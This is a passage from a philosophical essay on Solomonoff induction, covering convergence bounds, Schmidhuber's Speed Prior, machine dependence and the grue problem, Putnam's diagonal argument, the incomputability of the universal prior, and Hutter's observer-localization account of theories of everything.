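### How large the errors are

Defenders can reply that we want a predictor to converge soon, not just eventually. In *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, the constant in the dominance bound is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so the guarantee is better for sources with shorter programs. For a source whose shortest program is 100 bits long, the convergence theorem limits the total expected squared error to about 35. For another predictor whose constant for that source is only $2^{-10,000}$, the limit is about 3,466. Both predictors converge, but the second may make serious errors for as long as there are observers.

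This shows that the weights matter, but not that short programs should get the large ones. The weights have a fixed total, so giving more to short programs leaves less for long ones. A prior that gives more weight to some long program will do better if that program is true, and a defender of the universal prior still has to explain why the true program is more likely to be short.

Every mixture over the whole class includes $M$ as one of its forecasters. If a mixture has eccentric weights but gives $M$ a weight of $2^{-500}$, its total log loss exceeds $M$'s by at most 500 bits. It therefore exceeds the loss of a source with a 100-bit program by at most 600 bits, however little weight the mixture gives that source directly. Defenders can say that anyone who gives every forecaster in the class some weight ends up favouring short programs, within a constant factor. Sterkenburg can answer that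 a preference shared by every such mixture is little help in choosing between them. The 500-bit constant may also exceed all the relevant data an observer ever gets.

### Running time

So far we have counted only a program's length. A program that takes a billion years to print its first bit has the same weight in $M$ as a program of the same length that prints it immediately. Neither the random-bits argument nor the coding argument considers running time.

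Schmidhuber proposes to charge for time. He starts from a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, it runs each program of length $\ell \le i$ for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps, so in phase 20 a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program gets 32. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before. Schmidhuber then postulates that everything FAST cannot compute within time $t$ should have a total probability proportional to $1/t$. This leads to the *Speed Prior*,

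$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the inner sum is over the programs whose output begins with $x$ in phase $i$.

A program of $\ell$ bits that needs $t$ steps to print $x$ first does so in about phase $\ell + \log_2 t$, and again in every later phase. Its contributions from these phases add up to a Speed Prior weight of about $2^{1-2\ell}/t$. Doubling the running time halves this weight, and adding one bit of length divides it by four. Under $M$, a 20-bit program that needs $2^{80}$ steps gets 32,768 times the weight of a 35-bit program that needs $2^{10}$. Under the Speed Prior, the 35-bit program gets about a trillion times the weight of the 20-bit one.

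Schmidhuber argues for the postulate on the grounds that computing resources are limited. A sensible "Great Programmer" who computed all possible universes would use the fastest method and would be unlikely to continue into extremely late phases. Schmidhuber therefore predicts that the timing of beta decay, which physicists regard as random, should follow from a short and fast pseudorandom generator. He also predicts that the probability that our universe will last $2^n$ times as long as it has so far should be at most $2^{-n}$, provided that its later states are about as easy to compute as its earlier ones. He suggests that we lack evidence of a pattern in beta decay because nobody has looked for one systematically, but he admits that we have no upper bound on how long the search might take.

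The postulate is reasonable if something with limited resources really computes the universe. If programs are only our way of describing the universe, it is much less clear why a description that takes us longer to run should be less likely to be true.

The Speed Prior also has weaker guarantees. If an $\ell$-bit program prints the data in $t$ steps, the total log loss is at most about $2\ell + \log_2 t$ bits. For a program that takes $n^3$ steps to print $n$ bits, the $\log_2 t$ term is only about 60 bits when $n$ is one million. For a program that takes $2^n$ steps, the term is $n$ bits, which is as much as a forecaster loses by giving every bit a probability of 1/2.

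In exchange, an algorithm can compute $S(x)$ to any accuracy we want. The phases after phase $i$ contribute at most $2^{-i}$ in total, so twenty phases are enough to find $S(x)$ to within about a millionth. No algorithm can determine when an approximation of $M(x)$ has reached a given accuracy.

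## Two limits of the universal prior: it depends on a chosen machine, and no algorithm computes it

Every formula for $M$ so far has contained an unspecified universal machine $U$. There are infinitely many universal machines, and they give different priors. Even after we pick one, no algorithm can compute the resulting $M$. Defenders have a reply to each problem, but it is hard to give both replies at once.

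### The invariance theorem and its constant

Suppose $U$ and $V$ are both universal. Then $U$ can run an interpreter for $V$, and any program for $V$ becomes a program for $U$ once we put the interpreter in front of it. If the interpreter takes $c$ bits, no string's complexity on $U$ exceeds its complexity on $V$ by more than $c$. The same argument works in the other direction, so if $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter,

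$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

This is the *invariance theorem*. The constant depends on the two machines but not on $x$. For the priors, it means that $M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c} M_V(x)$, and the same holds with $U$ and $V$ exchanged.

If $c$ is 10,000 bits and the string has a billion bits, the two complexities differ by at most 0.00001 bits per bit of the string. Sterkenburg agrees that the choice of machine doesn't matter in this sense, where we fix the two machines first and then let the string grow. But he adds that if we start with a particular string and then choose the machines, the difference can be any size.

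To see why, take a random string $r$ of a million bits, whose shortest program on an ordinary machine $U$ is about a million bits long. Let $V$ be a machine that prints $r$ if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise passes the rest of its input to $U$. $V$ is universal because it can run any program for $U$ with a 1 added in front. On $V$, the string $r$ has a one-bit program, and the complexity of every other string rises by at most one bit. The invariance theorem still holds, but with a constant of about a million bits, since an interpreter for $V$ on $U$ has to contain $r$.

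The same trick can produce any prediction. Let $x$ be the data so far and $y$ any continuation, and suppose we build a machine that prints $x$ and then $y$ if its first input bit is 0. Half of all random inputs now produce $xy$, so the probability of $y$ after $x$ is at least $1/(1+M_U(x))$. If $M_U(x)$ was 1/1,000, this lower bound is about 99.9 per cent. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for short data we can always choose a machine that predicts any given continuation.

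Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, connects this freedom with a 1955 puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman called an emerald *grue* if it is green and we have already observed it, or if it is blue and we have not. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, the next one we observe will be blue. Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words a language treats as basic. Neth makes the same point about machines. Zeros forever is simpler than ten zeros followed by ones on a "natural" machine, but more complex on a "gruesome" one.

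We can build a gruesome machine by taking an ordinary one and inverting every output bit after the tenth. Suppose that on the ordinary machine "print 0 forever" takes 20 bits and "print ten 0s, then 1 forever" takes 35. On the gruesome machine the same two programs swap outputs. If these are the only candidates, then after ten zeros the odds are 32,768 to 1 in favour of another zero on the ordinary machine, and the same against it on the gruesome machine. We can't reject the gruesome machine for having an extra step, because a programmer who grew up with it could describe the ordinary machine as a gruesome one with an extra inversion. Nor can we pick the machine with the shorter description, because we would first need a machine to write the descriptions for. Rathmanner and Hutter looked for a formal definition of a natural machine and concluded that it is difficult to agree on one.

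### Whether more data removes the dependence

The usual defence is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. By dominance, the total log loss of $M_U$ exceeds that of $M_V$ by at most $c$ bits, however long the data. Neth derives a stronger form of agreement from a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962. If two priors assign probability zero to the same events, each gives probability 1 to their eventual agreement. They agree in the sense that the largest difference between their probabilities, over all events including those in the infinite future, shrinks to zero. Universal priors assign probability zero to the same events because they dominate one another (Neth first rescales them into ordinary probabilities).

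Sterkenburg notes, however, that for any two universal priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. On every sequence, the two priors are guaranteed only to assign probabilities within a constant factor of each other. With a constant of 10,000 bits, one prior can give the data up to $2^{10,000}$ times the probability that the other does, at every length. Spread over a million bits of data, this is a factor of at most about 1.007 per bit. Neth doesn't treat the exceptional sequences as an objection to Solomonoff, since Bayesian convergence theorems in general have such exceptions, and both priors give them a total probability of zero.

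I think the time convergence takes is a bigger problem than the exceptions. Consider a gruesome machine that starts inverting after bit $2^{40}$, roughly a trillion bits in. Its prior agrees exactly with the ordinary machine's on every string up to that length, but their predictions for the next bit swap the probabilities of 0 and 1. The interpreter only has to contain the number $2^{40}$ and an instruction to invert, perhaps 50 bits in all. So two machines can be close by the standard of the invariance theorem, share a trillion bits of evidence, and still disagree completely about the next bit. A few dozen more bits would then correct the wrong one.

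Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting prior knowledge in front of the data. If $y$ contains all of science and $x$ is a handful of new observations, the predictor extrapolates $yx$, which is long even though $x$ is short. This helps if we chose the machine without looking at the data, but not against the machine with the one-bit program, which can print all of science followed by anything we like. The defence therefore needs a rule that excludes machines with the data or a special date built in, and such a rule would amount to the missing definition of a natural machine.

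The defence is still fairly convincing when the choice is between ordinary programming languages, because an interpreter for one written in another is short compared with the data that science has collected. It is less convincing for theories of physics whose lengths differ by only a few hundred bits, or for an agent that chooses its own observations and may never collect the ones that would correct its prior. Neth grants that long-run agreement gives the theory some objectivity, but we still have no argument that, after seeing finitely many green emeralds, it is more reasonable to expect the next one to be green rather than grue.

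### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Carnap's attempt to base probability on logic. The argument applies to any method of prediction that people could carry out. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) says that Putnam took Carnap to be designing a "universal learning machine" and set out to prove that there cannot be one.

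Putnam imposed two conditions on such a machine. If the data follow any computable pattern, the probability it assigns to the correct next observation must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. It must also be possible to compute how many more confirming observations will bring that probability above 1/2. Later versions of the argument replace the second condition with a stronger and simpler one, that the probabilities are computable.

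To support the first condition, Putnam gave the example of a sequence in which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that scientists' existing methods could establish this pattern, so an adequate account of those methods must also be able to establish it. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted to allow only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of observations just before it.

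The proof takes any computable predictor and constructs a sequence that defeats it. Ask the predictor for the probability that the first bit is 1. If the answer is below 1/2, write down a 1, and otherwise write down a 0. Show the predictor this bit, ask about the next one, choose it by the same rule, and go on forever. Every bit in the sequence had a probability of at most 1/2 just before it appeared. But the sequence is computable, because these instructions together with the predictor's own program make a program that prints it. The predictor therefore fails to learn a computable pattern. (If it can only supply its probabilities to a finite accuracy, we choose a bit whose probability is certainly below 0.51, and the argument still works.)

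For Laplace's rule, the construction produces the endless alternating sequence 0101010101... Before any data, the rule gives a 1 probability 1/2, so we write 0. The probability of a 1 is then 1/3, so we write 1, which brings it back to 1/2, and we write 0 again. Laplace's rule loses about 11.4 bits on the first ten bits of the sequence and at least one bit on every later step. $M$ loses at most 20 bits in total if the program "print 01 forever" takes 20 bits. A better computable predictor would predict the alternation, but the construction would then produce a different sequence, which that predictor would predict badly.

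Putnam thought that his argument did not apply to ordinary scientific method. Scientists propose hypotheses and rely on the earliest proposal that still fits the data, so they will settle on the true computable hypothesis if anyone ever proposes it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that this leaves out where the proposals come from. An algorithm can work through a list of hypotheses, but no algorithm can produce a list that includes every computable one. If scientists may use an incomputable source of ideas, a Bayesian could use the same source and do just as well. I find this reply convincing, and it makes Putnam's argument as much a problem for the method he favoured as for Carnap's.

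### How Levin's semimeasures escape, and where the problem returns

A similar construction applies to functions on whole numbers. Suppose an algorithm could list all the computable functions $f_1, f_2, f_3, \dots$ that give an answer for every input. Then $g(i) = f_i(i) + 1$ would also be such a function, but it differs from every function on the list, so no such algorithm exists. If we also allow functions that run forever on some inputs, an algorithm can list them all. The contradiction disappears because $f_i(i)$ may never finish, and then $g(i)$ never finishes either.

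Levin's semimeasures avoid Putnam's construction in much the same way. The class includes forecasters whose programs may stop printing, and it contains $M$, which dominates every other member. To build Putnam's sequence against $M$, we would have to decide at each step whether $M$ gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, and an algorithm that only approximates $M$ may never settle the question.

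Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use the construction to prove that $M$ is incomputable. If we could compute $M$, we could also compute a sequence in which each bit has probability at most 1/2 under $M$, given the earlier bits. The first $t$ bits would then have probability at most $2^{-t}$. But a computable sequence has a program of some length, say 100 bits, so $M$ gives every initial segment probability at least $2^{-100}$. The two bounds contradict each other once $t$ reaches 101.

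So far this is a minor problem, since an algorithm can still approach $M(x)$ from below. A prediction, however, is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, and the approximations to the numerator and denominator both keep rising, so their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose that after an hour we have found programs for $x$ with a total weight of 0.04, half of it from programs that continue with a 1. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 1/2. If in the next hour we find programs with a weight of 0.06 that continue with a 0, the estimate drops to 0.2, and it may go up again later.

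Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no cleverer algorithm avoids this. If an algorithm could approach $M(1 \mid x)$ from below for every $x$, we would eventually find out whenever that probability was above 1/2, because the rising estimate would pass 1/2 too. We could then run the algorithm on 1, 11, 111 and so on, all in parallel, until the estimate for one of these strings passed 1/2. This must happen, because the sequence of all ones is computable and $M$ learns it. We then write down that string of ones, followed by a 0.

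We then write more 1s after the 0 until the estimate passes 1/2 again, which must happen because a sequence of 1s with a single 0 is also computable. We write another 0 there and repeat. This produces a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each placed where $M$ gives a 1 a probability above 1/2. But $M$'s predictions converge to the correct ones on every computable sequence, so the supposed algorithm can't exist.

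Leike and Hutter had already proved this result with a longer argument. They start from a known sequence in which every second bit copies the bit before it, but $M$'s probabilities for the copies do not converge to 1. If an algorithm could approach $M$'s predictions from below, the class would include a forecaster that follows $M$ on the other bits and gives the copies probability 1. $M$ would have to dominate this forecaster, which would require $M$'s probabilities for the copies to converge to 1.

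The predictions are still *limit-computable*, which means an algorithm can produce estimates that converge to the right value, although a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Leike and Hutter compare this to a program that we can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. If the program has run long enough, the answer will be close to correct, but we do not know how long that is. Leike and Hutter also work out what can be computed for several versions of the prior.

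| Quantity | What an algorithm can do |
|---|---|
| $M(x)$ | Approach the value from below |
| The prediction $M(1 \mid x)$ | Converge, with no guarantee that each step is an improvement |
| The rescaled prior $M'$ and its predictions | Converge, with no guarantee that each step is an improvement |
| $M$ restricted to programs that print forever | Not even converge, on some universal machines |

The restricted prior in the last row is so hard to compute because watching a program for a finite time cannot establish whether it will print forever. Leike and Hutter require any ideal of learning to be at least limit-computable, since an ordinary computer could not approximate it otherwise. $M$ meets this requirement, but the restricted prior does not.

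Sterkenburg doubts that limit-computability is much use to someone who has to make predictions. A forecaster must stop at some point and announce a number. If an algorithm decides when to stop, the procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If no algorithm can decide, it is hard to see in what sense the ideal is attainable. Looking for the best method among all limit-computable predictors does not avoid the problem, because Putnam's construction works there too if it has access to a device that answers halting questions.

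If we drop the demand for computability, he continues, we can use a simpler predictor, a weighted average over only the computable probability distributions. It also converges whenever one of those distributions generates the data, and it has no missing probability. The best remaining argument for $M$ is that an algorithm can approach its values from below but cannot do so for the average. However, a forecaster needs $M$'s predictions, and an algorithm cannot approach those from below.

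Putnam's conflict also occurs in theories that assign probabilities to sentences instead of sequences. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine a framework by Gaifman and Snir in which every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1. An arithmetical sentence is true in this framework exactly when its probability is 1, so a formula of arithmetic that defined the probabilities would also define arithmetical truth. Tarski proved that no formula can do that. The probabilities are therefore not even limit-computable, since a formula of arithmetic can define any probabilities that are. Using provability instead of truth makes them definable, but Mercier and colleagues still find no computable probabilities in that version.

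### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the universal prior usually respond to its incomputability by pointing to computable approximations. For example, we can search for short programs for a fixed time and weight the data by the shortest one found. With unlimited time, this search would find the true Kolmogorov complexity. Defenders also say that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run because all universal priors eventually agree, but Neth objects that the computable approximations need not eventually agree.

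An approximation we can use is a computable predictor, and Neth assumes that its probabilities add up properly. By Putnam's argument, it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. In that case the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins does not apply, because it requires the two to assign probability zero to the same events.

Two very crude priors show how shared evidence can increase disagreement. The first treats every bit as a fair coin toss. The second gives probability 1/2 to the same fair coin and 1/2 to zeros forever. If the data are all zeros, then after twenty of them the second prior gives probability almost 1 to another zero, while the first still gives it 1/2 and always will. As the zeros continue, the second prior's probability that they never end approaches 1, while the first's stays at 0. Neth cites a general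 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart (2018) that if one prior gives positive probability to an event to which another gives probability 0, it must also give positive probability to this kind of polarization.

We could avoid this by accepting only approximations that assign zero to the same events. But then they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences before seeing any data, whereas Solomonoff's prior was supposed to learn every computable pattern. So a defender who relies on convergence has to accept an incomputable prior. Relying on approximations instead means justifying the choice of machine and approximation method in some other way.

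It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Neth shows that approximations may disagree forever, but doesn't estimate how likely this is for good ones. A serious approximation would detect the endless zeros in the example, and observers may well never meet the patterns it misses. But relying on this means assuming more about the world than that it is computable, and the universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions.

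Neth also considers the defense that the approximations are only calculating tools and the real probabilities are those of $M$, just as an engineer who uses 3.14159 for π does not believe that π is 3.14159. He doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior, since such an agent can presumably represent and act on only a computable one, but he leaves open what it takes in general to have a prior. The comparison with π is also imperfect because the engineer knows how large the error is, while nobody can calculate a similar error bound for an approximation to $M$'s predictions.

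The dilemma is a problem for someone who wants a prior that is both objective and usable. It doesn't trouble Bayesians who think a prior expresses personal assumptions, because they never expected guaranteed agreement.

### A gold standard for prediction

Solomonoff thought the theory could be useful even though nobody can carry it out. In 1997 he wrote that algorithmic probability can serve as a kind of "gold standard" for systems of induction. Philosophers who study ideal rationality similarly argue that the ideal of consistency may show what would count as an improvement, even though no person has perfectly consistent beliefs. For Solomonoff induction, an improvement would be to search more programs for longer.

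Sterkenburg answers that *any* computable prediction method counts as an approximation to the universal prior on some machine. For example, we can build a universal machine that runs Laplace's rule at once when the input starts with 0, but counts to a billion before running anything else when the input starts with 1. If we allow only a million steps, the approximation to this machine's prior consists of Laplace's rule alone. We could do the same with a method that always expects the opposite of what has happened so far. Describing a field's prediction methods as approaching Solomonoff's ideal is therefore uninformative, because the description would fit any methods the field had.

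A defender can reply that we should fix a sensible machine in advance and then increase the time limit. On such a machine, Laplace's rule is no longer a good approximation, and longer searches find more patterns. That gives the standard some content, but most of that content comes from the choice of a sensible machine, and the theory treats all universal machines alike. Sterkenburg adds that no computable approximation can learn every computable pattern, which is the one property that made the ideal attractive. In his view, only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible remains. Adding "and prefer the simple ones" does not help much, because every predictor gives more weight to whatever is short in *some* code.

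I think he is right that we cannot use the ideal to rank two actual methods. We can still use it to show a particular failure, such as Laplace's rule never coming to predict the pattern 0101, but that requires only the one program that prints the pattern.

The same question has come up in research on neural networks. In the 2025 journal version of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues studied simple networks that compute functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. They set the parameters at random and recorded which function each network computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, with probabilities that roughly followed $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ measures how well a Lempel–Ziv algorithm, a relative of the one behind ZIP files, can compress the function. This hardly depended on how they drew the random parameters. They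 suggest that such a bias could help explain why networks do well on new data, if the data have simple patterns, and they see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that Solomonoff's theory explains it. Lempel–Ziv compression works by finding repeated pieces, so it can do little with the binary digits of π, even though a short program can print them. A preference for what this algorithm compresses is one inductive assumption among many, and Sterkenburg thinks researchers should ask which kinds of data it suits and where it fails.

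## Theories that describe everything and predict nothing

In Solomonoff's theory, a program explains some data only if its output begins with those data. Newton's laws instead describe a whole solar system, of which an astronomer's records are a tiny part, so predicting the records also requires specifying where the astronomer is. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that this addition, which physicists usually take for granted, can determine whether a theory is useful. A theory of everything can end up as a "theory of nothing" because the larger the world a theory describes, the harder it is to find the observer in it.

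Hutter, who has a doctorate in theoretical physics, presented the idea in Singapore in February 2010, at a conference for the eightieth birthday of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. The proceedings include a short version, *Observer localization in multiverse theories* (2011). The full paper appeared in September 2010 in the journal *Algorithms*, in a special issue in memory of Solomonoff. *The subjective computable universe* (2012), a book chapter by Hutter, extends the criticism to every model so large that its observers occupy random or remote places. In 2018 he gave a talk at the Perimeter Institute in Canada with the same title and abstract as the Singapore paper.

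### From one Earth to every possible history

Hutter arranges world models roughly by the size of the world they describe. The geocentric model has the Sun, Moon, planets and stars moving around the Earth. It predicted their motions well for its time, but astronomers had to fit many of its numbers by hand. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, which at first gave no better predictions. Hutter describes the Copernican model as much simpler, but it still needed epicycles (circles on circles), and the greater simplification came with Kepler's ellipses.

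Later theories covered more and more phenomena. The standard model of particle physics describes everything known except gravity, using about 20 constants that physicists can measure but not explain. String theory, a candidate for uniting the standard model with gravity, has essentially no free constants, but it allows many solutions, which differ in how the extra dimensions of space curl up (their *compactification*). In cosmology, the theory of inflation implies that the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see.

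Hutter finds that several multiverse theories treat unexplained features in the same way. They suppose that every version of the feature exists in some universe, and that we live in one of these universes. Everett's many-worlds interpretation does this for the outcomes of quantum measurements, and some string theorists do it for compactifications. Schmidhuber took this approach to its limit with a multiverse of all computable universes. If our universe is computable, this multiverse includes it, so we already have a true theory of everything.

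An even easier way to get a theory of everything is to use an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses. Such a sequence contains every finite string with probability 1. If the whole history of the visible universe can be recorded in a finite file, like an extremely detailed three-dimensional film, then the sequence contains that file too. Hutter compares this to Boltzmann's idea that a large enough random universe will have some orderly regions that look like ours. For readers who don't believe in true randomness, he offers the sequence of all binary numbers written in a row, which a simple program can print.

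| World model | What it describes | What a user must add |
|---|---|---|
| Geocentric | Sun, Moon, planets and stars moving around the Earth | Many fitted numbers |
| Heliocentric | Planets moving around the Sun | The observer's planet |
| Standard model with gravity | Nearly all known phenomena | About 20 constants |
| String theory | The same phenomena in one framework | The right compactification |
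| Inflationary cosmology | A universe far larger than its visible part | The observer's region |
| Multiverses | Many universes with different properties | The observer's universe |
| All computable universes | The output of every program | The program for our universe |
| Random bits | Every finite history | An address about as long as the history |
| Binary numbers in a row | Every finite history | An address about as long as the history |

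### An address as long as the history

The last string in the table begins

$$1\;10\;11\;100\;101\;110\;111\;1000\dots \;\to\; 110111001011101111000\dots$$

It is the binary version of a number that the British economist David Champernowne described in 1933. One line of code can print it. It contains every finite string, because any string that starts with a 1 is itself a binary number, and any other string becomes one with a 1 in front.

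Suppose the history we care about is 10110. This is 22 in binary, so it is the twenty-second number in the list. Its address in binary is therefore 10110, which is the history itself. Similarly, the address of a one-gigabyte film is a number of eight billion bits, and those bits are the film. In Hutter's case, the history is a snapshot of the whole of space and time, and the user would have to supply all of it.

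A history may also appear earlier by chance. For example, 10110 first appears three bits before the number 22 begins, across the end of 21 and the start of 22. This rarely shortens the address much, because short addresses are as scarce as short programs. Fewer than one history in 1,024 has an address that saves more than ten bits.

If the history follows simple laws, we can shorten the address by writing a program that calculates it. But that program would have to contain the laws, which are the theory of physics that the string was supposed to replace.

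Without an address, our past doesn't help us predict our future in Champernowne's string. Suppose we find every place in the string where the last ten bits we saw occur, and count what comes next. The string is *normal*, which means that every string of $n$ bits occurs in it with the same relative frequency, $2^{-n}$. So 0101010101 followed by a 0 has a frequency of $2^{-11}$, and so does 0101010101 followed by a 1. If we could equally well be at any of these places, the next bit is 0 with probability 1/2, and a million more bits of experience would not change that.

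### Precision and coverage

Hutter judges theories by their *predictive power*, which consists of *precision* (how accurate a theory's predictions are) and *coverage* (how many phenomena it can predict). He uses "prediction" to mean a claim about observations that nobody has used yet, usually future ones. Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons, scores very high on both precision and coverage, although it leaves out gravity and radioactivity. Its calculations are extremely difficult, but Hutter does not count that against it because he is judging what the theory implies, not how easily we can work it out.

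A theory can contain the truth without predicting anything. If a forecaster publishes all 1,024 possible sequences of rainy and dry days for the next ten days, one of them must be right, but together they don't help anyone predict the rain. Picking out the right sequence takes ten bits, as many as the sequence itself. Champernowne's string has the same defect on a larger scale, since it includes every phenomenon but doesn't make any observation more likely than its opposite.

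String theory has a milder form of the problem. It is more elegant than the standard model, but Hutter says it is in some respects less powerful unless the right compactification is specified. With that compactification, it reduces to the standard model, so it predicts at least as much.

His other example is the physicist Lee Smolin's baby universe theory, in which every black hole produces a new universe with different properties. Infinitely many such universes include one with our properties, so in a sense the theory explains why ours exists. By itself, the theory predicts little about the next measurement. It would predict much more if we also specified which universe is ours, because that would fix the quantities that vary between universes.

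This is a little unfair to Smolin, because his proposal also makes a testable prediction. In his proposal, universes that form many black holes have many offspring, so most universes should have properties that favour black holes, and physicists can check whether ours does. Making that prediction requires only some idea of which addresses are common, not our exact address.

Schmidhuber makes his multiverse predict things in a similar way. He points out that the weak anthropic principle, the observation that we must find ourselves in a universe compatible with our existence, leaves many candidates. He therefore adds a prior $P$ over universes and applies Bayes' rule:

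$$P(\text{you are in } x) = \frac{P(x)}{\sum_z P(z)},$$

where $x$ is a universe that contains you and the sum is over all such universes. For him the prior $P$ *is* the theory of everything, and the bare collection of universes is not.

The Singapore paper claims that including the observer's location is both necessary and sufficient to avoid theories of nothing. If that means an exact location, "necessary" is too strong, since probabilities over locations can be enough. But Hutter is right that Schmidhuber's formula is incomplete. It compares universes, and an observer also needs to know where in a universe he is. For example, if we treat Champernowne's string as a single universe and give it probability 1, we can be certain that we are in it and still be unable to predict the next bit.

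### Moving away from the centre

The last example also shows why Hutter does not blame multiverses as such. He sees no sharp difference between a universe and a multiverse. He compares Champernowne's string to an infinite version of Fantasia, the land in *The Neverending Story*, where everything happens somewhere. The string is a perfect map of that land, but a traveller who doesn't know where he is can't use it. Inflation raises the same problem less severely, because distant regions of an inflated universe may have different properties.

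Hutter traces the problem back to childhood. A young child believes it is the centre of the world, so its own position is always (0, 0, 0). Later it learns that there are billions of other people who each feel just as special, which raises the question of why it is this person and not another. The geocentric model still puts humanity at the centre, but the heliocentric model raises the question of why we live on this planet and not on one of the other seven. Modern cosmology adds the question of why we are near this star in this galaxy, which most people accept has no answer.

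An unanswered "why" is a loss of predictive power, which is easier to see if we ask what someone could predict from the theory alone. For example, Mars sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky. The heliocentric model does not determine when this will next happen until we add that we are watching from the Earth, because an observer on Venus would see it at other times. The geocentric model needs no such addition because it already places the Earth at the centre.

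The addition takes only three bits, enough to pick out one planet of eight. In return, astronomers got simpler orbits and, after Kepler, more accurate predictions than any geocentric model had given. Newton then described falling apples and the motion of planets with the same law of gravity. Hutter concludes that these early moves gained much more predictive power than they lost.

A theory that describes a very large universe can still be worthwhile, because doubling the number of places where we might be adds only one bit to the address. A universe with $2^{100}$ regions (about $10^{30}$) needs an address of only 100 bits, which is worth adding if the theory predicts even a few hundred bits of data that we could not predict before. Champernowne's string is not worthwhile because it also contains every alternative to our history, and ruling those out takes as many bits as the history has.

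### The critical point of sanity

Hutter expects every reader of his list to accept the theories up to some point and call the rest bogus. That point varies between people and between centuries, and moving the Earth from the centre of the universe once seemed insane. Some Nobel laureates now take string theory and even some multiverse theories seriously. The multiverse of all computable universes has a few serious proponents. Hutter had not seen anyone discuss his string of binary numbers before. So he doesn't trust the scientific community to decide which theories are bogus, and looks for a formal criterion.

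Hutter calls the multiverse of all computable universes the "sanity critical point", because there the gain from a shorter theory and the loss from having to locate the observer roughly cancel. On its own, this multiverse predicts nothing. To find our universe in it, we need the program that generates our universe, and that program would be a theory of everything in the ordinary sense. Physicists who accept the multiverse therefore still have to find that program. If they do, they can attach it to the multiverse, and the combination is almost as good as the program alone, because it is longer by only the fixed number of bits needed for the instructions to run all programs.

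Champernowne's string comes out much worse in Hutter's account because the address is the entire history. This comparison seems too harsh, since someone who had the program for our universe could also use it to calculate our address in the string, for a few more bits. The better reason to separate Champernowne's string from the outputs of all programs up to a given length is that an observer with no address can learn something from the past only among the programs' outputs. All histories of the same length are equally frequent in Champernowne's string, but histories with short programs are more frequent among the outputs, just as random programs print a thousand zeros far more often than random typing does.

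### Why falsifiability and elegance are not enough

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule out some observation we could make. Many scientists would reject Champernowne's string by this rule because it rules out nothing. Hutter accepts that the multiverse of all computable universes can't be disproved either if our universe is computable, but he calls falsifiability a dogma and thinks it helps little in choosing between theories.

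Hutter's 2010 argument is a version of the puzzle about green and grue emeralds. It compares the ordinary model with a rival that differs only from, say, 2020 onwards. Both models are falsifiable, so falsifiability gives no reason to prefer the ordinary one.

A follower of Popper could reply that the falsifiability rule is meant to exclude theories, not to rank the survivors, and that it excludes the right ones here. That is a fair defence, but the rule only sorts theories into falsifiable and unfalsifiable, so it can't measure how much predictive power a theory has lost. The result also depends on whether we count the observer's address as part of the theory. Champernowne's string with an exact address allows only one value for the next bit, so it is as falsifiable as a theory can be, yet it is useless to anyone who does not already have the data.

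According to Hutter, physicists are guided by elegance and mathematical consistency as well as success with past data. They had reason to prefer the heliocentric model before it predicted anything better, because it had fewer numbers to fit. But if we measure elegance by how short the program that generates the world is, Champernowne's string is more elegant than the multiverse of all computable universes, which is more elegant than both the standard model and string theory, so elegance alone would select the theory that predicts least. Hutter therefore keeps the preference for short descriptions but counts the instructions for finding the observer as part of the theory's length.

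## Hutter's complete theory: a program for the universe and a program for the observer

Hutter's proposal uses two programs. The *universe program* $q$ generates the whole history of a universe, including its initial conditions. The *observer program* $s$ takes that history as input and extracts what one observer sees. Hutter calls the pair $(q, s)$ a *complete theory* and scores it by the sum of the two lengths, where lower is better.

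### The pair and the selection rule

The reference machine $U$ first runs $q$ and prints a string $u^q$. This could be the detailed film of the universe from the last section, followed by zeros if the universe comes to an end. The machine then runs $s$, which can read $u^q$, and prints a second string:

$$o^{sq} = U(s, u^q).$$

This is the sequence of bits that the observer receives. Hutter avoids disputes about human minds by using a video camera as the observer. The program $s$ then has to contain the camera's position, its direction and the way it turns light into bits. A camera films an instrument's dial, not the electrons inside it, so nobody has to settle what it means to observe an electron. Testing a theory only requires comparing the bits that the pair produces with the bits that the camera recorded.

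Suppose the observer has recorded $t$ bits so far. For a person, these would include everything learned at school, from books and from experiments. Hutter keeps only the pairs that reproduce all $t$ bits, so that

$$o^{sq}_{1:t} = o^{\text{true}}_{1:t},$$

and from these he selects the pair with the smallest value of

$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s).$$

To forecast, we let the selected pair run on past bit $t$.

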